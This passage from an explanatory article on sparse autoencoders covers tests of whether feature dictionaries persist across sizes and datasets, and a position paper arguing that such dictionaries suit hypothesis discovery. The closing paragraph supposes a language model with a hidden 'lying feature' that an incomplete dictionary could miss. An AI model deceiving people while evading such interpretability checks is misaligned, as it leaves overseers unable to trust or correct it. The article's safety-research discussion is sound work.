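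A dictionary that is too small for the whole list should, under further assumptions, still recover the commonest atomic features. This leads to three predictions, which Peng and colleagues tested on two *embedding models*, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers:

- *Features in a small dictionary should persist in larger ones.* About 70% of the directions in a dictionary of 4,096 had a match in every larger one, up to 131,072.
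- *Autoencoders trained on different texts should share features.* Depending on the texts, 26% to 59% of directions matched. For PCA, the figure was mostly 0% and never above 15%.
- *Large dictionaries should contain both general and specific features.* Dictionaries with 65,000 or 131,000 directions were best at recovering every level of three known hierarchies, one of which grouped cities by region.

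The third prediction was the most surprising, because other researchers had seen general features split into specific ones as dictionaries grew. Peng and colleagues saw this too. A feature for words beginning with "a" worked well in a small dictionary and badly in medium ones, where features for "ab" and "ap" took over some of its words, but it returned in the largest. When they allowed more active features in the smaller dictionaries, the dip in performance disappeared, so too strict a limit may have caused the splitting.

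These are real tests, since the predictions could have failed, but they do not establish that atomic features exist. Between 41% and 74% of the directions had no match when the training texts changed. This is still compatible with the theory, because the unmatched directions could be features that are rare in one collection or mixtures that a larger dictionary would separate. Peng and colleagues have also not yet tested the predictions on the inner layers of a language model, where most of the disputed results come from.

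### Suggesting hypotheses instead of certifying them

A dictionary can be useful even if it is incomplete and changes with the random seed. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) argues that critics have mostly tested sparse autoencoders on the wrong tasks, those in which the researcher already knows the concept. One evaluation used 113 yes-no questions, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player, and found that classifiers built on the autoencoder's features did no better than classifiers built on the original activations. This is not surprising, because the autoencoder receives only those activations and loses some of their information. In another evaluation, asking a language model to mention the Golden Gate Bridge worked better than strengthening the corresponding feature. After such results, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it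 would give sparse autoencoders lower priority.

*Position* recommends sparse autoencoders for tasks where the researcher doesn't start with a particular concept in mind. For example, a newspaper might want to know what makes readers click on a headline. An autoencoder trained on headlines supplies thousands of candidate concepts, such as protests, economic inequality or cats, and the researcher looks for those that predict clicks. An ordinary classifier could also predict clicks, but it would not provide a list of concepts that people can read.

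For this purpose, it hardly matters whether a feature would reappear with another seed. If headlines about protests get more clicks in new data, the finding holds however the researcher came up with the idea. The clicks serve as labels, which the autoencoder did not have. The new data are essential because even if none of 16,384 features were related to clicks, about 800 would pass a test at the usual 5% level by chance.

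It is harder to check a hypothesis about the language model itself, such as which concepts it represents while adding two numbers. Researchers have no click count to test it against, so they have to change the feature and see whether the model's answer changes as expected. The frozen dictionaries' editing scores suggest that researchers should also try the same change with random directions for comparison.

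This defence does not support the original hope of showing that a model will never lie. A dictionary that omits most features can still give a researcher ideas, but a safety guarantee requires a complete list. If an autoencoder had recovered 9% of a model's features and none was for lying, that would be very weak evidence that the model had no such feature, because a lying feature could easily be among the other 91%.
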